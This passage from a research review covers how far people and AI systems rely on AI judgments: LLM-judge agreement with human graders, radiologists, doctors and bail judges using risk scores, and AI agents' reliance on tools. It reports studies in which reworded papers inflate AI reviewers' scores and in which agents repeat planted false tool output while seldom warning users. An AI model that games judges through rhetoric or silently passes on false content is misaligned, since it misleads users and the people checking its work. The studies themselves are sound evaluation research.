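Changes in people's opinions of the model were not significantly related to the quality of their work. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for opinions of the model's usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for opinions of its intelligence. The changes depended much more on whether the model had met people's expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively) and on how much their confidence in doing the tasks with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

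This second result needs some caution because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed poorly with people's on two of the three tasks. That could hide a real connection between quality and opinion. Also, someone who reports that a model exceeded her expectations is partly reporting that her opinion of it rose. The evidence for the description's effect is stronger because the researchers assigned the descriptions. A company that validates an LLM judge against users' ratings should therefore hide the models' names from those users, or it may be testing the judge against the models' reputations.

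### Where agreement is high and where it falls

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the same three LLM judges on nine sets of work that people had already rated. The judges were fast, low-priced 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The table shows how often their ratings exactly matched the human labels on six of the sets.

| | LLM judges | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemistry answers** | 76–79% | None |
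| **Chatbots' health replies** | 70–80% | None |
| **Answers from the Reddit set** | 65–72% | 55% for a human rater |
| **Whole conversations** | 47–57% | 65% for a human rater |
| **AI assistants' replies** | 39–55% | 60% for a rule that ignores the reply |
| **English learners' essays** | 14–30% | 51% for a human rater |

The chemistry and health sets used yes-or-no criteria, which a judge can often get right by luck, while the essays were scored on five levels. Comparing the LLM judges with human raters is more informative. On the essays, a typical human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters about half the time, much more often than any of the three LLM judges did. The chemistry labels came from one teaching assistant, so some of the LLM judges' apparent errors may have been the assistant's.

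The researchers repeated the test with a higher-priced model from each company, and separately with the original models set to reason for longer. On every set with graded levels, the LLM judges and a specialised scoring model called Jev still agreed with one another more than they did with people.

Human raters agree more in some school subjects than in others. Baumartz and colleagues found at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. Many of the medical criteria concerned whether a student had named a particular diagnosis or treatment. The raters' agreement (alpha) was 0.97 for one treatment, but 0.04 for whether an economics answer reached a conclusion in one of the four tasks.

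Baumartz and colleagues replaced one human rater at a time with a language model. For 91 of 103 criteria, the best combination of model and prompt kept the group's agreement at least as high as before. But they chose from about 50 combinations on each task, and the average combination lowered agreement. If each of 50 combinations had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. The real chance is lower because the combinations resemble one another, but a school would still need to test the chosen one on new answers.

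They also review earlier work on short answers. Emirtekin and Özarslan tested GPT-4o and three other models and found that the models agreed with people more on facts and definitions than on inference. In a study of mathematics and English by Frohn and colleagues, 11 language models agreed with one another more than human raters did. That consistency doesn't make the models right, as the example of the two teachers shows.

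Comments on students' work seem harder to rate. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*) collected 360 comments on students' explanations of short computer programs. Three researchers and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the comments for quality. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.55 to 0.58 between pairs of researchers and 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each researcher. Agreement with o1 was highest on whether a comment gave away the answer (0.53 to 0.63) and lowest on whether it identified what the student had got wrong (0.14 to 0.28). The researchers had practised together on 60 comments, while o1 received only the written rubric, which may explain part of the gap.

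### Too few high marks

People gave the learners' essays a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 36% of cases, while none of the three LLM judges did so in more than 4.2%. If a judge gives a 3 to most good essays as well as most average ones, it underrates the best students the most, and a teacher can't use its scores to find them.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from their rubric. The LLM judges also received no sample essays to show what a 5 looked like. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because the researchers averaged the human marks and rounded halves up, which affected 47% of the labels and raised the average label by about 0.23. Another specialised scoring model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a 4 or a 5 11% of the time and matched 47% of the labels, so AI scoring doesn't have to be as harsh as the three LLM judges were.

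Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors. The three LLM judges repeated its wrong rating 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so the "wrong" rating was sometimes defensible. Still, the median of several judges' ratings never clearly beat the best single judge.

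LLM judges can mark too high as well as too low. In Morabito and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored the work about a quarter of a point higher than people did. A school therefore can't assume that a score adjustment based on another group's essays will suit its own.

### Higher marks for a model's own output

Chen and colleagues collected 360 comments, 90 written by o1 and the rest by nine teaching assistants. The researchers rated the comments without knowing who had written each one, and gave o1's an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the assistants' 7.91. o1's ratings were higher than the researchers' for its own comments and lower for the assistants', so they put the two groups in the right order but exaggerated the gap.

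This doesn't prove that o1 recognised its own writing, because it might have favoured longer comments. Its comments averaged 61 words, while seven of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 40. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the bias persists even when a different model does the rating. If so, language models may favour similar writing, and using another company's model as the judge would not fully solve the problem.

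The study by Morabito and colleagues offers weaker evidence from a newer judge. GPT-5 gave an average of 3.85 to work that people had produced with GPT models and 3.56 to work produced with Claude models, while human raters gave the same work 3.52 and 3.40. The GPT models therefore led by 0.29 in GPT-5's ratings and by 0.12 in the human ratings. This 0.17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but more than half of the lead in GPT-5's ratings might come from the judge, which matters to anyone choosing between the models.

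### Rewording a paper without changing the research

Scientific conferences have begun to receive papers revised with AI, and some reviewers use AI to assess them. Earlier studies found that reviews by language models agreed only partly with human reviews and often missed serious weaknesses. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone could change a model's assessment.

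The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, whose average human ratings ranged from about 1 to 8.5. Two language models rewrote each paper, changing one aspect of its presentation at a time, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning. Five models then reviewed the original and rewritten versions. The table shows the average change in the overall score for four of the six aspects.

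| | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| **Emphasis on favourable evidence** | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| **Boldness of claims to novelty** | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| **Breadth of the conclusions** | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| **Sophistication of the language** | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The effects varied widely between combinations of rewriter and reviewer, reaching +0.93 for emphasis on evidence and −0.73 for more cautious claims to novelty. An author who describes her results modestly could therefore be rated lower than one who did the same work and promoted it. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference.

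These changes may not all be errors. The rewriters could alter tables and captions, and a reviewer might reasonably give a higher score to a paper that makes its comparisons easier to see. All the reviewers of the rewritten papers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would have reacted less.

Li and colleagues also found that papers with low initial AI scores tended to score higher after rewriting, while those with high initial scores tended to score lower. Random variation would produce the same pattern, since a paper that scored low by bad luck will probably do better on a second review. Asking the AI reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, a larger effect than any rewording had. An AI reviewer's score therefore means little to someone who doesn't know the prompt.

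### Changing the scale

An LLM judge's rating can depend on the grading scale, so an item it rates 3.5 out of 5 may not get 7 out of 10. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six language models to rate the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each model's ratings were consistent across the scales when it judged how similar two sentences were or how toxic a text was, but much less consistent when it judged the overall quality of a chatbot's answer or a summary.

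To compare the models with people, the researchers used an intraclass correlation, which is lower when one rater marks everything higher than another. An ordinary correlation ignores that difference. If people give three essays 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. The intraclass correlation is

(M_I − M_E) / (M_I + (k − 1)M_E + (k/n)(M_R − M_E)),

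where n is the number of items, k is the number of raters, and M_I, M_R and M_E measure the variation between items, the variation between raters and the variation left over. In this example they are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the result is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

Twelve graduate students and the six models rated 150 items on all three scales. The students' average ratings agreed best with the models' on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the scale from 0 to 10. The best scale differed between kinds of task, each kind had only 25 items, and several of the models are now old, so this result isn't a general reason to use the 0 to 5 scale. But a teacher who has measured an AI judge's error on one scale can't safely assume the error will double on a scale twice as long.

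### Correcting an average with a hand-graded sample

Suppose a school district uses an LLM judge to mark 10,000 essays and gets an average of 3.9. Teachers also grade a random sample of 200 of the essays by hand, and the AI's marks on those essays average 0.3 higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is

AI average on all essays − average of (AI mark − teacher's mark) on the sample = 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6.

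The district also needs to know how precise this is. If the differences between the AI's and the teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the correction is 0.8/√200, or about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 3.5 to 3.7. (The sampling error in the AI's average over 10,000 essays is small enough to ignore.)

The teachers' 200 marks alone would have given an estimate with a standard error of about 0.07, if the marks have a standard deviation of 1. The district would then need about 312 hand-graded essays to match the corrected estimate's precision, so for this purpose the 10,000 AI marks save the teachers from grading about 112 more essays.

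Marks from a worse AI judge can make the estimate less precise. If they have the same spread as the teachers' marks but a correlation of only 0.3 with them, the differences between the two sets of marks have a standard deviation of √(2 − 0.6), or about 1.18. The simple correction then gives a standard error of about 0.08, and the district would do better to use the teachers' 200 marks alone.

The correction must also be specific to the domain. If the judge scores history essays 0.3 too high and lab reports 0.2 too low, subtracting 0.3 from both leaves the lab reports' scores 0.5 too low. The same problem appears in the comparison between GPT and Claude. By the human raters' standard, GPT-5 scored the GPT models' work about 0.33 too high and the Claude models' work about 0.15 too high. Subtracting the average error of 0.24 from both would leave the GPT models' lead at 0.29, while subtracting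 each family's own error reduces it to 0.12.

Correcting an average doesn't correct individual marks. A judge that gives every essay a 3 has no average error if half of them deserve a 2 and half deserve a 4, but every mark is wrong. The corrected average also keeps any bias that the teachers share, because their marks define the error.

### When graders see the AI's score first

All of this assumes the teachers grade the sample without seeing the AI's marks. Suppose they see those marks first and move their own 40% of the way towards them, a weight of advice of 0.4. The teachers' average rises from 3.6 to 3.72, so the AI appears to mark only 0.18 too high. The district then subtracts too little and reports an average of 3.72.

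The AI judge will also seem much more accurate than it is. If the two sets of marks have equal spreads and a true correlation of 0.3, the same movement raises their apparent correlation to about 0.71. A district could then conclude that the AI closely matches its teachers' own judgment, when they agree largely because the teachers moved their marks toward the AI's.

The validation studies above don't measure how much AI ratings change the judgments of graders or peer reviewers in practice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier, a one-line hint from an AI persuaded 17% of people to abandon a correct answer they had been very confident about. Teachers marking essays may be swayed more, because no answer is plainly correct, or less, because they have more experience of marking than those participants had of the questions.

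Morabito and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding GPT-5's scores from their human raters. A school can do the same for its sample, and in ordinary grading it can have teachers record their own mark before they see the AI's. This takes longer than approving a mark already on the screen, so a busy school may be tempted to skip it.

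## How do professionals use scores about people and cases?

Many doctors, judges and social workers receive a score or suggestion about a patient, defendant or family before making the decision themselves. They have training that most participants in the earlier experiments lacked, and their mistakes can cause someone to lose their health, freedom or children. Researchers have found both over-reliance and under-reliance among them, sometimes within the same profession.

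### Radiologists and an accurate program

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI program's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The program used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

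The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the program's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when they were uncertain. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the program lacked.

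Distrust of the program doesn't seem to explain this. The radiologists saw figures on its performance and 50 examples of its output before they started. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds).

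The radiologist's own odds come from assessing the case without AI. The AI evidence is how many times more likely the program's prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent, given what she has already seen. If she combines the two correctly, b (the weight on the AI evidence) and d (the weight on her own odds) are both 1. The researchers call it "automation neglect" when b is smaller than d, and they estimate that the radiologists gave the program too little weight in this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

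The radiologists also treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Considered alone, the program's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. But the prediction partly reflects a shadow she has already taken into account, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of about 27%. If she overlooks the overlap and gives the prediction half its proper weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by √4, or 2, and arrives at 33%, which is too high even though she underweighted the program.

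If she had remembered the overlap and still given the prediction half its weight, she would have reached about 23%, closer to the right figure than her original 20%. Agarwal and colleagues show that in their model, AI assistance always helps people whose only mistake is to underweight it. The radiologists' combination of mistakes made some of their decisions worse. The researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most patients to either a radiologist or the program alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the program's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the two correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

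Radiologists may come to accept more of a program's findings as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all.

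Rejection rates alone can't show whether this was an improvement. If 20% of the program's positive findings were false throughout, the radiologists rejected too many at the start and too few by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a coarse measure of how well radiologists read scans.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms and brain scans

The best-known evidence of over-reliance among radiologists comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had written themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The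 table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large in every group, but it doesn't show that the radiologists should have relied on the suggestions less. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would have rejected about 6 of the 28 right suggestions among the last 40 and corrected only 2 of the 12 wrong ones. She would have rated about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 28 if she had copied every suggestion. Her main problem was discrimination, because she rejected right suggestions more often than she corrected wrong ones. A very experienced radiologist would have rated 28 or 29 correctly, about the same as copying every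 suggestion.

More experienced readers were also less swayed by an AI program's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. When the program raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of their readings, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without the program. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These figures are rough because each group did only 30 readings in each condition.

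These results are compatible with the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. They estimated how much weight radiologists gave a program across a range of predictions, while the mammogram and aneurysm studies focused on errors that the researchers had selected or planted. A radiologist who generally gives a program too little weight can still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong.

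### Doctors and students given flawed advice

Language models can give doctors reasoning as well as an answer, and several trials have tested what happens when the reasoning is bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

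The physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap of about 14 points in correct diagnoses, the gap on those cases was about 29 points. It might have been larger if everyone had used the advice, but only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Everyone in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

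Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical training 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third saw correct AI explanations, a third saw misleading ones and a third saw none. *AI misinformation ‘significantly’ lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026), from the medical news service AACE Endocrine AI, gives the results from an early, unedited version of the paper.

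| | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 3) | Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| **Correct explanation** | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| **Misleading explanation** | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Teng and colleagues conclude that for these students the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones. Students who saw a misleading explanation chose the answer it supported on about 64% of questions, while students who saw no explanation chose that answer on about 20%.

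The lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to interpret. Over-reliance can't explain why students who saw them still got 77% of the questions wrong, because students who followed whatever they read should have followed the correct explanations too. The correct and false explanations were similar in length and format, but the correct ones may have indicated the answer less clearly, or the right answers may have seemed less plausible to beginners. The questions were also very hard for this group, since 21% is close to chance with five options. Students who knew more might have benefited more from correct explanations and been better at rejecting false ones.

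*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when a language model gave them bad advice, even with a convincing rationale, and that their resistance increased with clinical experience. Laypeople were more easily swayed. The model's explanations improved their accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians in Pakistan were less resistant than those in the Columbia study even though they had taken a course on AI, perhaps because they had less experience or harder cases.

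### Why nobody knows what detained defendants would have done

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Researchers have difficulty testing whether the judge does better than the score, because they can't find out what detained defendants would have done if released. Radiology experiments can avoid this problem by asking a panel of experts for the correct diagnosis.

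The selective labels problem arises when the decisions under study determine which cases have known outcomes. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 800 people, including 700 whom the judge released and 100 whom she detained. If 90 of the shared 700 missed court or were arrested again, the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 90 to 190, or 11% to 24%, depending on what the other 100 would have done. The algorithm could have done better or worse than the judge, and we can't tell which from her records.

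Banks have the same problem with applicants they turn down, who never get the chance to repay. Doctors have it too, because they order a definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues used the opinion of five specialists as their standard instead of medical records.

### Judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a given level. The later conduct of the people these judges released therefore shows roughly how similar defendants would have behaved if stricter judges had released them.

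For each level of the score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had made the decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not count as less accurate. The results depend on extending the line correctly, although several methods gave similar answers. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

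The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention. On average, their overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

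Most of these judges would have been more accurate if they had relied more on the algorithm. Requiring them to follow it in every case would have reduced misconduct on average, but would have lost the benefit of the best judges' skill. A court would struggle to exempt only the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. The best judges did not differ much from the others in age, politics or years on the bench, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

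Bail suits this kind of analysis because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas judges also consider blame when they sentence people. Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores as advice. The scores lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. That leniency was a mistake if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but judges have traditionally treated young people as less to blame, which a risk score doesn't measure.

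Some overrides have been followed by better outcomes. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers who could override a risk score when deciding how closely to supervise someone. When officers chose closer supervision than the score recommended, reoffending fell consistently. This doesn't prove that they were good at spotting dangerous parolees, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. If so, officers could have got the same result by choosing people at random. Closer supervision also takes more staff time and intrudes more on parolees' lives.

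### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to help workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. The program uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home, and it displays the risk as a score from 1 to 20.

After the county introduced the program, a technical fault made some of the scores it displayed too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Those decisions had generally moved closer to the program's assessments since its introduction, so workers were taking it into account. But they were more likely to override a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even though they couldn't see the correct score.

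These workers could tell accurate scores from faulty ones in real work, though the mammogram study suggests that professionals can't be counted on to do so. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score based on faulty inputs would sometimes have conflicted with what they knew. Errors might have been much harder to catch if the program had the right inputs but drew poor conclusions from them, because those errors would have been more like the workers' own.

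The study is limited because a "right" score here means the one the program would have displayed if it had worked properly, and that score could still have been wrong about the child. Selective labels make this hard to check, since the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate.

### Why some professionals catch errors and others don't

In all three settings, people could improve on a score when they knew something relevant that it left out. The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and the call workers had the caller's account. In the bail study, the better and worse judges seem to have used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The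 worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was not especially predictive of misconduct.

Extra information can therefore make an override better or worse, and few professionals have a way to learn which facts matter. A bail judge finds out when people she released commit crimes, and newspapers report such cases, but she never learns which of the people she detained would have returned to court without incident. Angelova and colleagues found that after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

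Radiologists in the X-ray experiment spent under three minutes on each patient and received no feedback on which of their diagnoses were right. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance to an assistant's accuracy, and there is little reason to expect professionals to do so.

Lack of time may also matter. In the bail court, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. But more time doesn't solve the problem on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six patients and could consult other sources, yet the flawed advice still misled many of them.

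Professionals also have to answer for their decisions, which can affect how they use a score, regardless of its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She argues that judges face less blame when a defendant they released on official advice commits a crime.

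Under Albright's explanation, the extra leniency could still be right. If judges had been detaining harmless people out of fear for their reputations, the recommendations may have brought them closer to the decisions they would have made without that fear. But the explanation also means that a hospital or court can't conclude that its staff find a score trustworthy just because they often agree with it.

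### Does working with AI erode skill?

Most studies of reliance cover a few hours or days, but a professional may use the same program for years and lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use a program that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without the program, and the researchers compared 648 of these from the three months after it arrived with 795 examinations from the three months before.

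Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the program arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower after it arrived. All of the doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by beginners who had never learned to work without the program.

The drop may have causes other than lost skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with and without AI, so doctors may have used the program for the patients who seemed most likely to have growths. That would lower the detection rate among the rest without any loss of skill. The workload or other conditions at the centres may also have changed. Even if the program did cause the drop, doctors may have been less attentive because they expected prompts, and they might have recovered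 after a few weeks without it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to repeat the study at other hospitals, randomly assign the days on which doctors work without the program, and continue long enough to see whether detection recovers.

Students may face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) call this "never skilling" in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. They also describe a study with more encouraging results, in which Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under supervision during 12 months of clinical placements. Students who used the tools more later reported a better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, and people may overestimate how much AI has taught them.

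Losing skill also changes how much it is rational to rely on the AI. In the earlier example, the best weight on the AI's estimate was 0.82. If the person gets out of practice and the spread of her errors grows from 10 points to 12, the best weight rises to about 0.89. She would be right to rely on the AI more, even though relying on it may have caused her loss of skill. A researcher who measured only whether her reliance suited her accuracy and the AI's would find nothing wrong. The loss would appear when the program failed or when she moved to a hospital that didn't have it.

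### European law on relying on a score

In the European Union, the legal rules that apply to a score can depend on how heavily someone relies on it. EU data-protection law generally forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Even when such a decision is allowed, the person usually has a right to contest it and to have a human review it.

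SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, argued that these rules did not apply to its scores because it only calculated a probability and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in a case brought by a woman whose loan application had failed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with a poor score.

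The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court avoided this by placing duties on SCHUFA. It did not specify how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases presumably draws on it strongly enough, but a bank that weighs it against an applicant's income and savings, and follows it in 80% of cases, is harder to classify. As with the agreement rates described earlier, some of those applicants would have got the same answer without the score.

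Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names. High-risk uses include credit scoring and many uses in courts and public services. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

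Article 14 has a term for over-reliance but none for under-reliance. A reminder about automation bias might have helped the physicians and students who accepted false advice. The bail judges already overrode their algorithm in 18% of cases, mostly with bad results, and a reminder that made them override it more often would probably have increased misconduct. People with the power to overrule a system under Article 14 also need to know when they are likely to be right, but few courts or hospitals collect the outcome data they would need to learn this.

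## Do AI models themselves rely sensibly on other sources?

AI models increasingly consult other sources before they answer. A model that writes a search summary reads web pages. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in several steps, may run a program or ask a second model for a report. At each step, the model has to accept, check or discard what it receives, and the person who reads the final answer often can't tell which it did. If the woman with the painkiller asks a model that has just read a mistaken web page, what happens to her depends on how much the model relies on the page as well as how much she relies on the model.

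### False search results and wrong sums

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools with altered output. When a model searched the web, the results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In other tasks, the altered tools were a second model that summarized documents and a program that did arithmetic. The table shows how often the false content ended up in the final answer.

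| | All questions | Questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Web search** | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| **Another model's summary** | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| **Arithmetic program** | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this reliance was reasonable, because a model's own knowledge goes out of date and a program that does arithmetic is almost never wrong. The researchers also used the same false answer in every search for a given question, so a second search could not expose it.

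The models' handling of obvious problems is harder to defend. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time. In about 90% of the cases where two Qwen models reported a wrong sum, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict, usually along with the correct value. But across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user, even though one sentence would have given the user a reason to check.

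Models can also rely on a tool too little. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that models with free access to a source that was always right still answered 19% to 96% of problems themselves, depending mainly on the task. They used an ordinary tool only slightly more often on problems they would have got wrong alone than on problems they would have got right (a median difference of 5.6 percentage points).

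### A test with a computable best choice

Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that specify a source's accuracy and the loss from each mistake. In each one, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or take over. The researchers can calculate which choices have the lowest expected loss.

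One scenario has a small job in domain X, a job in domain Y and a final job in X. In each domain, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, independently of the other domain. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but gives no information about the partner. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability in X, which is then equally likely to be good or weak.

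Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The chance that the partner is good in X rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875.

The software change lowers the probability that the partner is reliable to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner's chance of success on the final job is then 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.735. Delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the 3.5 for the backup. If the partner had failed the first job, the expected cost of delegating the last one would be 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup.

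The first decision therefore affects the third. Delegating the small job costs 1.12 on average, which is 0.68 less than the backup. Delegating it also provides information worth another 0.23, because without evidence about the partner's work in X, the model would do best to pay 3.5 for the final backup every time. The total expected cost is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it doesn't.

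### Checks that cost more than they save

The table shows how often each of seven models made the best choice at all three stages. The last column covers 32 scenarios in which the best first move was to skip an optional check of the partner.

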